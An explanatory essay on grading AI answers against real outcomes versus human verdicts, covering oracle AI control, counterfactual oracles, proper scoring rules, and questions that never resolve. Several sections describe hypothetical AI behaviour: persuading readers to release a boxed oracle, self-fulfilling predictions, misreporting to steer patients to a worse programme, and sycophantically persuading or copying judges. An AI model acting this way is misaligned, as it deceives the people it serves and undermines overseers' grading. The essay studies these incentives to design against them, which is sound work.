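# Questions that never resolve and the use of human judgment to grade AI answers

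## What is the difference between grading an answer against the world and against the asker?

People ask AIs for forecasts, diagnoses, advice and explanations. Developers who train an AI to answer such questions need a grade for each answer, because training adjusts the AI toward whatever earns higher grades. The grade can come from an event in the world, as when the next day's weather shows whether a forecast of rain was right. It can also come from a person who reads the answer and decides how good it is.

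A gardener asks whether it will freeze tonight, hoping to leave the seedlings outside. If the answer is graded against a thermometer reading, only the temperature affects the grade. If the gardener rates the answer a minute after reading it, a confident reassurance may well get a higher rating than a correct warning. A system that learns from many such ratings will learn what gardeners like to hear as well as when to expect frost.

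By 2012 writers on AI safety were arguing about a more extreme version of this problem, in which an AI far more capable than its users raises its grade by manipulating them. Grading answers against events is one remedy, but many requests, especially for explanations and advice, have no event that settles them. For those, the grade has to come from a person's judgment or some stand-in for it.

An oracle is an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with so narrow a design. A question resolves when an observable event or a mechanical check settles which answer was right. World-grading scores an answer against an outcome that nobody's opinion of the answer can change. The alternative is a verdict, in which a judge decides how good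 or how true the answer is. The judge is a person or model, and may be the asker or someone else. An asker-targeting incentive is reward that an AI can gain by matching or changing the beliefs of the asker, or of a judge in the asker's place, instead of by being right.

### Tool AI and the instruction to inform the user

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces one of his objections, that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI. He modelled this kind of AI on Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to use or ignore it. The program does not maximise any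 overall quantity that rises when the driver follows its route, so Karnofsky saw no reason for it to trick anyone.

Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool and described it as two instructions: calculate which action would maximise some parameter on the existing data, then summarise the calculation for the user in a friendly way. An agent has the same first instruction, but its second is to carry out the action. He also distinguished tools from oracles, which he understood the institute to describe as either hostile agents locked in a box or systems with a carefully designed wish to be helpful. On his account, a tool has neither hostile nor helpful wishes.

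Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that the friendly summary leaves out most of the difficulty. A fixed drawing routine can display a route, but the full reason behind a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of positions. If a far more capable program proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users could not check that the protein would fold as predicted. Something has to pick the few sentences the user will read from everything the program could display. Yudkowsky's more formal version of "inform the user" was roughly to model the user and the universe, predict how well the user's beliefs will match the universe after each possible message, and output the message with the best predicted match. The harmless-sounding instruction therefore tells a program to choose its outputs by their effect on a person's beliefs.

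Yudkowsky then considered what a designer might reward, beginning with the accuracy of what the user comes to believe. He adapted an example from a commenter in which a sick person asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies, with 99.999 percent reliability, that death is near and unavoidable. The person despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and removes the disease at no cost. If the designer instead rewards good outcomes and ignores whether the user understood anything, the program can tell the user something false, as long as acting on it leads to whatever the program counts as good. A reward for the user's happiness would favour messages that persuade the user to take drugs.

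In the first case, the patient holds a true belief, which the program has made true by stating it. Rewarding outcomes permits a false belief, and rewarding happiness makes it nearly irrelevant whether the belief is true. In each case, though, the program can raise its score by influencing the person who reads the answer. These are thought experiments about an extremely capable optimiser, and they show only that the specifications permit such answers, not how likely a real system is to find them.

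The researcher Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in *Tools versus agents* (2012). If a plan's summary counts as good when people in the future would agree that it was, a plan to lobotomise everyone could be summarised as "cure all humans" and pass, because nobody would be able to object. Armstrong argued that any test based on human reactions to the summary invites such plans, and that an "objective" definition of a good summary would have to include everything people care about, which is the problem the tool was supposed to avoid.

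The key question seems to be whether anything optimises the display step. Karnofsky's account of Google Maps holds because fixed code draws the map, regardless of the effect on the driver. Yudkowsky's argument applies once a search over possible messages, scored by their effect on the reader, replaces that code. In the later discussion, Karnofsky pointed out that programmers routinely build usable displays for software that works nothing like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that the winning entry in Netflix's film-recommendation contest blended 107 algorithms, and that the reasons for any one of its recommendations would be much harder to extract.

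Karnofsky partly revised his view in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (Open Philanthropy, 2016). He wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, might make agents much easier to build than tools, and that it also made transparent algorithms hard to achieve. He still saw some potential in the tool idea. But a system that learns from rewards on its finished answers has no separately written display step. The reward shapes the calculation and the wording together, so a great deal depends on what the reward measures.

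### Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts

Grading an answer against what happens keeps the user's opinion out of the grade, but a poorly chosen scoring formula can reward overconfidence. Suppose an event has probability 0.7, and count it as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. If the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the result, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 averages only 0.30, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain when it isn't.

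The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a repair in 1950. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and his solution was to square the distance. Written as a reward, with F for the result and o for the report, the rule is

S(F, o) = −(F − o)².

(Waghmare and Ziegel treat the score as a penalty, so their version has no minus sign and lower is better.) For the event with probability 0.7, three possible reports score as follows.

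| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

An honest report earns the best average score. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports o, the average score is −p(1 − p) − (o − p)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when o equals p and negative otherwise. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if someone who believes that the outcome follows a certain distribution maximises the expected score by reporting that distribution, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Such rules have long been used in practice. Waghmare and Ziegel mention two public forecasting tournaments,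 Good Judgment Open, which scores participants with the squared-error rule, and Metaculus, which uses a logarithmic rule.

The same method works for quantities such as prices, where the honest report is the expected value. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, construct a family of such rules from smooth, strictly convex curves. For any such curve g, the score is g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), which is the height, at F, of the line that touches the curve at o. The forecaster's average score is the height of that line at the expected value of F. Because the line lies below the curve everywhere except at o, the forecaster does best by reporting the expected value. Choosing g(o) = o² gives Brier's rule plus F², which the report cannot change.

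A proper rule rewards an honest forecast of whatever the designer puts in the place of F, and that could be a verdict. If the event has probability 0.7 but the asker will mark it as true with probability 0.2, and the asker's mark is what counts, then a report of 0.2 scores −0.16 on average and a report of 0.7 scores −0.41. The rule is still proper, but it rewards forecasting the asker's mark instead of the event.

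The other gap is in the term −p(1 − p), which the forecaster supposedly cannot affect. The term is −0.21 when p is 0.7 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, so an oracle whose answers can push an event toward certainty scores better for doing so, even if all its reports are accurate. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (Everitt et al., 2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within the week. Investors read the prediction and lose confidence, the company fails, and the system is rewarded for a correct answer. A machine can check this outcome, but people's opinion of the answer still decides the grade because it changed the outcome. World-grading therefore requires an outcome that people's reactions to the answer cannot affect.

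### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed an oracle to meet that requirement. They pessimistically assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it from confinement, and that release brings the highest possible reward. Under those assumptions, a reward-maximising oracle produces the output that gets it released. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove that motive, but it would also make the oracle useless, because a correct answer would earn no more reward than a wrong one.

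Their counterfactual oracle keeps the early switch-off and restores a reward in a small, random share of cases. It works like this:

1. A person asks about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's stock price in three months, and the oracle produces an answer o.
2. With a small probability, an erasure event E happens, which hides the answer from everyone.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only afterwards do people read the answer.
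4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome, takes the value of F from a source fixed in advance, and pays the oracle according to a proper scoring rule. That ends the episode, the period over which the AI's reward for one answer counts.

In symbols, the reward is R′ = I_E R, where R is the ordinary score for accuracy and I_E is 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose erasure happens once in a hundred questions. In the earlier example, a report of 0.7 now earns −0.0021 on average and a report of 1 earns −0.0030. Every average shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the reports does not change.

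The oracle now forecasts F only for the cases where its answer is erased. Unerased cases contribute zero reward whatever the answer is, so only the erased cases can distinguish a better report from a worse one. Because the scoring rule is proper, the best report is the expected value of F in those cases, which Armstrong and O'Rourke write as E(F|E). (The first E stands for "expected value" and the second for the erasure event.) Nobody reads the answer when erasure happens, so the answer cannot affect the value being forecast, and E(F|E, o) equals E(F|E) for every answer o. A message that would persuade a reader to open the box earns nothing, because the reward is fixed at zero whenever someone reads the answer.

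Everitt and colleagues reach the same result with a causal diagram. In their framework, a system can have an incentive to influence some part of the world only if a chain of causal arrows leads from that part to the system's reward. An ordinary question-answering system has an arrow from its answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to its reward. A counterfactual oracle never has both the incentive to influence the world and the ability to do so, because one of these arrows is always missing. When people read its answer, its reward is fixed at zero, which removes the arrows into the reward. When nobody reads it, there is no arrow from the answer to the world.

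Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, showed that the design does not depend on a reward function. A system that only predicts the next observation in a series can do the same job if it always predicts as though it had just received a message announcing an erasure. Armstrong also suggested comparing the predictions made with and without the erasure message to estimate how much an answer would change the thing it describes.

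### A test with 26 companies

The drawback of this is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer, but its users do see it. To illustrate the difference, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In an erasure event, company number i earned 26 − i, so profits ran from 25 down to 0. When the public saw the prediction, investors and customers reacted, and the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 would earn 7.8 if the public saw a prediction of 6.

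The network learned only from erased episodes, and its squared error on those fell to zero. In the episodes where the public saw the prediction, the error stayed above zero however long the training went on. By the profit formula, if people read a perfect forecast of what profit would be with the prediction unseen, the real profit always comes out 30 percent higher than the forecast. For the company headed for 6, the only published prediction that would have come true is 10.5. A system trained for accuracy on published predictions would move toward that figure and so raise the company's profit.

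Whether the gap matters depends on how the answer is used. Someone deciding whether to invest may prefer a figure that the oracle's own influence has not inflated, but a tax office that wants to know next year's actual receipts would get the wrong number. The experiment shows that the network learns the intended quantity, but it is a weak test of safety. The network is so simple, taking a company's number as input and producing a profit figure as output, that it has no way to search for messages that would manipulate a reader.

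### What the design takes for granted

E(F|E) is meaningful only if the question has an outcome that arrives even though nobody has read the answer. A machine must then record the outcome and compare it with the answer without human help. If a person opened the erased answer to mark it, the answer could influence them while the reward was at stake. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore make their safety claim conditional on a checking system that the oracle cannot manipulate.

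Hiding the answer does not always stop it from affecting the outcome. People who lose an answer to erasure will be tempted to ask again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle can anticipate the second, its best answer becomes a forecast of a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and the prediction can again be self-fulfilling. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think this rule would be hard to keep, because operators want answers to all their questions and would rephrase the ones they lost. They also describe two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but accounts for the effect of the other's, so the pair can settle on a prediction that comes true because people believe it, even if both companies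 follow the procedure correctly.

The oracle's reward must also depend only on the current episode. An answer that people read earns zero, but this makes the oracle indifferent to its readers only if nothing they do later can increase its reward. If later rewards counted too, the oracle could benefit from distorting an answer today to get easier questions next month. Rubi and Johannes consider it plausible that many training methods produce systems that treat each prediction in isolation, but they are uncertain about this and know of no way to make it more likely. They also complain that learning only from erased answers is slow and expensive. If one answer in a hundred is erased, an operator has to pose a hundred questions on average, and wait for an outcome, to get one training signal.

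Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which does not use erasure. People read every answer, but the oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators believe to be safe, so Armstrong and O'Rourke are willing to let human judgment set the grade. For example, a funder who wants to know which of several research projects is most promising could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. That assessment may be "entirely subjective". The short list limits what an answer can do to a reader, but the reward still depends on the funder's opinion, and the oracle cannot explain its choice.

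They are stricter about the counterfactual oracle. Its questions must concern things that can be "carefully and fully specified", so that the automatic system can score the answer correctly when an erasure happens. Their example is a doctor asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's reply is informative only if, in an erasure event, somebody gives the treatment and lets the system record what happened. The decision to run that test cannot depend on an encouraging answer, because nobody sees the answer in an erasure event. If a hospital would try the treatment only on the oracle's advice, the system would have no result to score.

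## Which questions never resolve, and why?

The hospital could change its policy and try the treatment whatever the oracle said, but many questions have no such remedy. Usually no event would confirm an explanation. People who follow advice never see what would have happened otherwise. Long-range claims can't be checked until far in the future, and people don't agree on what vague or value-laden questions mean.

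Suppose someone asks why a restaurant closed. The closure has already happened, and nothing that happens next year will reveal the reason. People can still check some of what an explanation implies. If the answer blames a rent increase, they can look at the lease to see whether the rent went up. But the rent may also have gone up for the restaurant next door, which is still open, and no one can tell from a lease how much the rent mattered compared with the food.

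A forecast of the sea level in 2100 has a clear outcome, but that outcome will come too late to train any system now in use. If a counterfactual oracle made this forecast and its answer were erased, the episode would stay open for more than seventy years.

"Is this neighbourhood safe?" has no outcome until someone decides what counts as safe. A developer can ask instead how many burglaries the police will record there over the next twelve months. That question will resolve, but it is a different question and doesn't help a parent worried about traffic. Words such as "fair" are harder to replace, because two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about what is fair.

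### The fundamental problem of causal inference

The statistician Paul Holland gave a precise account of why the road not taken is missing. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, built on a model that he credited to Donald Rubin. Take a person u who could receive either a treatment t or an alternative c, and let Y be some later measurement, such as a test score. The person has two potential results: Yₜ(u), the score after the treatment, and Y꜀(u), the score after the alternative. The effect of the treatment on that person is the difference,

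Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u).

Nobody can observe the effect of a treatment on one person, which would mean comparing that person's results with and without it. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. The test at the end of the year gives only the score for the programme the child took, so the effect on that child can't be calculated.

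Even a person who flicks a light switch only seems to see the room both with and without the treatment. Holland pointed out that they are assuming the room would otherwise have stayed dark, and that anyone who had just watched the light flicker on and off by itself would doubt it. Laboratory scientists make a similar assumption when they treat two carefully prepared samples as identical. These assumptions may be very plausible, but nobody can test them directly.

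Statisticians get round the problem by estimating the average effect instead of the effect on each person. If chance decides who gets which treatment, the people who get t should resemble those who get c, and the difference between the two groups' average results estimates the average effect. An education official choosing one programme for a whole state often needs that average, but it may be little use to one pupil. A programme that raises half the pupils' scores by ten points and lowers the other half's by ten has an average effect of zero, even though it changes every pupil's score.

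Holland also distinguished the effects of causes from the causes of effects. "What does this treatment do?" is a precisely defined question, even when the effect is hard to measure, whereas "What caused this illness?" is not, and he thought its answer was "always subject to revision". Researchers may first attribute a disease to bacteria, then to the toxins the bacteria produce, and later to particular chemical reactions. Each answer is reasonable at the time. To score such an explanation, a grader would first have to decide how much of the mechanism a good answer must explain, which can't be settled by observation.

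### A patient with back pain

A patient has a herniated disc, which means that part of the cushion between two vertebrae bulges out and can press on a nerve. The patient asks an AI whether to have surgery and why the pain began. This request contains at least six questions, though it sounds like two.

| Part of the request | What could settle it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How much pain will I report a year after an operation? | A questionnaire, if I have the operation | Nothing |
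| Do patients recover faster, on average, with surgery? | A randomised trial | Nothing, if patients keep to their assigned treatment |
| Would I have recovered without the operation I had? | No observation | The road not taken |
| Will the operation cause trouble in thirty years? | Waiting | Time |
| Is faster relief worth the risk? | The patient's own priorities | An agreed meaning of "worth" |
| Why did the pain begin? | Tests can narrow it down | An event that confirms the reason |

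Even the question about averages has been hard to answer. The Spine Patient Outcomes Research Trial randomly assigned 501 patients at 13 centres to surgery or conservative treatment. It found no statistically significant difference between the groups on its main measures for up to two years, according to *Effectiveness of intra-venous steroids for preventing surgery for lumbo-sacral radiculopathy*. But within a year, 41 percent of the patients assigned to surgery had conservative treatment instead, and 43 percent of those assigned to conservative treatment had surgery. Both groups therefore included many patients who had surgery and many who did not, which could easily have made a real difference between the treatments too small to detect.

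SPORT also followed 743 patients who chose their own treatment. According to *Crucial trials in neurosurgery*, those who had surgery reported significantly greater improvement, beginning by six weeks and lasting at least two years. But patients who choose an operation may differ from those who decline one in how much pain they have or what they expect from surgery, so the operation did not necessarily cause the difference in their results. *Nonsurgical treatment outcomes for surgical candidates with lumbar disc herniation* describes a systematic review that concluded that surgery brings faster relief and that long-term outcomes are similar with or without it. If an AI told the patient this, evidence could support or undermine its answer.

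Whether a patient should have surgery depends partly on the patient's preferences and circumstances. Some patients refuse recommended surgery because they fear it, or because they hope to improve without it and give little weight to its modest long-term benefit. A patient who cannot work until the pain stops may reasonably choose differently from one who can wait. If the AI recommends surgery and the patient feels well a year later, that doesn't show the advice was good, because the patient might have felt just as well without the operation.

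It is even harder to determine why the pain began. About 90 percent of patients with low back pain have no clear anatomical cause for it, according to *Contemporary clinical perspectives on chronic low back pain*. Their scans often show worn or herniated discs, but doctors struggle to attribute the pain to any of these. One reason is that people without back pain have similar wear, as *Nonoperative treatment for pain sensitization in patients with low back pain* notes.

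That figure is in dispute. Suzuki, Kanchiku and colleagues (2016) reported in *Diagnosis and Characters of Non-Specific Low Back Pain in Japan* that orthopaedic clinics in one Japanese prefecture reached a specific diagnosis for 250 of 320 patients, or 78 percent. The doctors there used X-rays, physical examinations and injections of anaesthetic. If numbing one spot stops the pain, that event is good evidence of where the pain comes from, but it doesn't show why the spot began to hurt in March. The gap between the two figures may come from differences in patients and methods, but it also suggests that clinics disagree about what counts as finding a cause. An AI graded on whether it matched the doctor's diagnosis could get different grades for the same explanation at different clinics.

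### How much of what people ask resolves?

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how common such requests are. It used language models to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations on OpenAI's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. By the end of that period, practical guidance made up about 29 percent of use, and writing and seeking information made up about 24 percent each. Over the whole period, two kinds of practical guidance, tutoring or teaching and general how-to advice, accounted for 10.2 percent and 8.5 percent of messages. Programming accounted for 4.2 percent and mathematical calculation for 3 percent.

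None of these categories lines up exactly with questions that resolve. Chatterji and colleagues illustrated the difference between information and guidance with a runner, who might ask for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times, which anyone can look up, or for a training plan suited to their fitness and goals. A runner who follows the plan will get a finishing time, but won't learn what time they would have run on another plan. Writing is mixed as well. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise change text they supplied. A program can check whether a summary has copied a date correctly, but no event shows whether it kept the right points.

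Requests for guidance and writing make up about half of ChatGPT use, and most of them probably have no outcome against which the whole answer could be graded. Most requests for information probably have a correct answer, and code and calculations are the easiest to check by machine. Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by purpose and found that about 49 percent asked for information or advice, 40 percent asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11 percent did neither.

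More recent figures look similar, though the products have changed. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that requests for guidance, writing and information were still the most common, while those involving images and other media had grown to 7.8 percent of messages. Asking was still the largest category outside work. People were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task at work as outside it.

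Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classifies what the company's model Claude produces rather than what the user asks about. Explanations were the most common output of conversations in the chat and Cowork products, at 17 percent, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent and guidance at 11 percent. In personal conversations, explanations made up 25 percent and recommendations 22 percent. Code and other technical work accounted for about a sixth of all conversations.

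A narrower definition of advice gives a much smaller number. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, which made up about 6 percent of its sample. More than three-quarters of these concerned health, careers, relationships or money. Anthropic can use automated tools to read what Claude told some 38,000 people about their lives, but the transcripts don't include how the advice turned out. Anthropic noted that they also could not show whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

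The usage figures count each message once, whatever its value, so they cannot establish that the most valuable questions never resolve, as people who worry about grading by verdict sometimes argue. Some evidence on value points the other way. Coding was still the top use of Claude in February 2026, at 35 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, and tests can check much of what a program does. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding as one of the high-value uses that early adopters favour. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the company's published samples probably underrepresent business and technical uses, because they leave out business accounts and its coding product Codex.

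The amount of computing spent on a request is only a rough guide to its value. Anthropic found that in work conversations, tasks from better-paid occupations generally used more tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. But tokens measure computing, and a two-line answer about whether two drugs are safe together can matter more than a long program. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about one-twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks.

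Chatterji and colleagues argue that much of ChatGPT's economic value at work probably comes from helping people make decisions, which would make advice one of its most valuable uses. It seems that a large share of use has no outcome to grade answers against, and that some of this use concerns people's health and savings. The stronger claim that unresolvable questions are the most valuable ones is still a guess.

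### Making more questions resolve

Changing the format of a mathematical proof can remove the need for human judgment in checking its steps. If a proof is written in ordinary language, other mathematicians have to read it and agree that it is correct. If it is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program checks every step against fixed rules. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. The program doesn't assess whether the theorem was worth proving or whether the proof helps anyone understand why it is true.

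Advice needs a different method. The funder in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example could back a second project for comparison. Someone who can take only one action can instead ignore the advice at random some of the time.

A hypothetical clinic with two exercise programmes shows why chance is necessary. Programme A helps 60 percent of patients and programme B helps 10 percent. An AI reports a probability of success for each, the clinic uses the programme with the higher report, and the AI receives the squared-error score for that programme. If the AI is honest, the clinic uses A, and the AI's average score is −0.24. If it instead reports 0.05 for A and an honest 0.1 for B, the clinic uses B, which fails 90 percent of the time, as forecast, and the AI's average score improves to −0.09. The false report about A does not lower its score because nobody tries A, so a proper scoring rule rewards the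 AI for steering patients to the worse programme.

Suppose the clinic instead chooses at random, following the advice 95 percent of the time and using the other programme 5 percent of the time. The AI can still arrange for most of its score to come from the more predictable programme, so the clinic must also divide each score by the probability of choosing that programme. This multiplies scores from the programme used 5 percent of the time by 20, and scores from the other by about 1.05.

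| How the clinic chooses and scores | Average score for honest reports | Average score if the AI reports 0.05 for A |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the advice | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Follows it 95% of the time, without weights | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| Follows it 95% of the time, with weights | −0.33 | −0.63 |

The weights work because they cancel the probabilities. If the clinic uses a programme with probability q and divides its score by q, that programme contributes q × (score ÷ q), or the score itself, to the average. Both forecasts therefore count fully whichever programme the AI recommends, so the AI cannot gain by moving patients from one programme to the other.

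*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) proved a general version of this result. In a decision market, traders forecast what would follow from each possible action, and a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose one. To give traders a reason to report honestly, the decision maker must give every available action some chance of being chosen, including the ones that look bad. Lowering the chance of choosing a bad action raises the maximum the decision maker may have to pay traders.

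Getting honest advice this way has two drawbacks for the clinic. One patient in twenty gets the programme that the AI expects to be worse, which lowers the success rate from 60 to 57.5 percent. The scores also become very noisy. If a patient recovers on B despite a forecast of 0.1, the penalty rises from 0.81 to 16.2. Cutting the random share to 1 percent would put fewer patients on the worse programme, but the penalty for the same surprise would rise to 81, and the clinic would need many more cases for the noise to average out.

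This doesn't overcome Holland's problem, because the clinic still sees only one result for each patient. It can reward honest forecasts of what would happen under A and under B, but once a patient has recovered on A, it cannot score the claim that the same patient would have failed on B. The arithmetic also requires knowing the probability that a patient receives each treatment. In SPORT, where more than 40 percent of each group switched treatment, the random draw did not fix the chance that a given patient would have surgery. Few people would choose at random whether to marry or emigrate, even one time in a hundred.

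Researchers who can't randomise the real world may be able to use a simulated one. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a programme called FOCUS, short for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings. Forecasters studied what had happened in simulated worlds, including some from the strategy game Civilization V, and estimated what would have happened under different conditions. The organisers could score those estimates because a simulation, unlike history, can be run again with one thing changed. If the simulation involves chance, they need many runs, and the right answer is the share of runs in which the event occurs. This method grades counterfactual reasoning about the simulator. Anyone who relies on it for a question about a real war has to assume that the skill carries over, because they can't rerun the war to check.

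### Dated questions and the people who read the result

Even a question with a deadline and a public outcome can need someone to decide the answer. In 2025 the prediction market Polymarket let people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit, but others disagreed. Traders had traded more than 200 million dollars on the question. Polymarket sends disputed results to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, and in July they settled the question as "No". Photographs showed what Zelensky wore, so the dispute was over the meaning of "suit", a word that had seemed too ordinary to need a definition.

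*Augur* (2015) describes a more elaborate procedure for another prediction market, Augur. The person who creates a market names a source for the result and chooses someone to report it. Anyone who holds Augur's token can challenge the report by staking tokens on a different result, and each successful challenge raises the stake required for the next. If the stake on a challenge reaches 2.5 percent of all tokens, the token splits into separate versions, one for each possible result, and holders must choose between them. Reporters on the losing side forfeit their stakes. Augur treats the reporters' consensus as the truth when it pays traders.

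Augur's designers expected reporters to settle markets honestly because traders would abandon any version of the token whose markets settled falsely, leaving it worthless. That seems plausible for one of their examples, the high temperature at San Francisco's airport on a given day as reported by a named weather service. A trader can look up the number and see which version settled falsely. A question about a suit has no number to look up, and a reporter who wants to keep their stake has reason to guess what the other reporters will say. Augur discourages such questions by letting reporters declare a market invalid if its wording is ambiguous or subjective, which costs its creator a deposit, but the reporters also decide what is ambiguous.

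An oracle rewarded according to the Polymarket result would have done best by predicting how the token holders would vote, regardless of what the photographs showed about the jacket.

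## What does an AI gain by targeting the judge once a person settles the question?

When a person settles a question, as Polymarket's token holders did, the verdict takes the place of the outcome in the scoring rule. Let J be 1 if the judge endorses a claim and 0 otherwise, let q be the probability of endorsement, and let o be the probability that the AI reports. The squared-error score, −(J − o)², then averages

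−(o − q)² − q(1 − q).

The probability that the claim is true no longer appears in the score, so the truth affects the score only if it affects the judge. If nothing the AI writes can change q, the AI's best report is q. If its wording can change q, the AI can also gain by making the verdict more predictable, as the bankruptcy forecaster did by making the company's failure more certain.

Suppose an AI gives a claim a probability of 0.7, and the judge, left alone, would endorse it 40 percent of the time.

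| What the AI does | Chance of endorsement | Report | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its own probability, in neutral wording | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.33 |
| Reports the judge's likely verdict, in neutral wording | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.24 |
| Reports its own probability, in persuasive wording | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.11 |
| Persuades the judge and reports the likely verdict | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.0475 |
| Talks the judge out of the claim and reports that | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.0475 |

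Copying the judge improves the score by 0.09, and persuading the judge improves it by about another 0.19. An AI that reports an honest 0.7 in persuasive wording also beats one that copies the judge's opinion, so a developer who checked only the reported numbers could miss the problem. In the last row, the AI does just as well by talking the judge out of a claim the AI considers probably true, because squared error rewards a predictable verdict in either direction. A reward for approval, which is closer to how developers train chatbots, increases only when the AI raises q.

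A more accurate judge can leave the AI little to gain from copying the judge but still much to gain from persuasion. If the judge is right 90 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false, the chance that the judge endorses it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. An honest report of 0.7 then scores only 0.0016 worse than copying the judge. But if persuasive wording can still raise the chance of endorsement to 95 percent, it improves the score from about −0.22 to −0.0475. A judge that accurate may be harder to persuade, but being right when left alone is a different skill from resisting a good argument for something false.

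### Prediction, persuasion and changing the judge

An AI can exploit a judge's mistakes without influencing anyone, as long as the verdicts differ from the truth in ways it can learn to predict. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between answers. The paper traces sycophancy, or agreeing with users whether or not they are right, to people's preferences rather than to a failure to model those preferences accurately. On that account, if raters prefer agreement, a perfect model of their preferences would also score agreement higher.

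Persuasion works only if the judge sees the answer before deciding and the decision depends on something in the answer other than its truth. The usual theory of scoring rules excludes this by assumption. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace the assumption to a 1956 paper in which John McCarthy stated that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. They prove that without this assumption, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee accurate forecasts in general.

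The AI's best report may not even match the judge's chance of endorsing the claim. Suppose that chance is 0.2 plus half the probability the AI reports. If the AI reports 0.4, the judge endorses the claim 40 percent of the time, so the report matches exactly and scores −0.24. If the AI reports 0, the chance of endorsement falls to 0.2 and the report scores −0.20. The AI does best by reporting that the claim is impossible, although it believes the claim is 70 percent likely and expects the judge to endorse it 20 percent of the time.

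Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that under fairly mild assumptions, when a report influences the outcome, the best-scoring report is almost never an accurate forecast of what follows it. They studied this partly because designers might use such rules to train oracles. When a question has two possible answers and the report's influence is limited, they can construct rules that bring the best-scoring report as close to accuracy as they like, but they show that this is impossible with three or more answers. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and proposed a class of rules that avoids this. But when the outcome is a judge's verdict, even a rule that fixes this problem rewards an accurate forecast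 of the verdict, which can still be false.

An AI can also gain by changing the judge's later beliefs or circumstances, but only if the change lasts and later verdicts count toward the reward the AI is maximising now. *REALab* (2020), which presents a simulated setting for studying tampering with feedback, starts from the example of a personal assistant whose influence might lead its user to approve of actions they would once have rejected.

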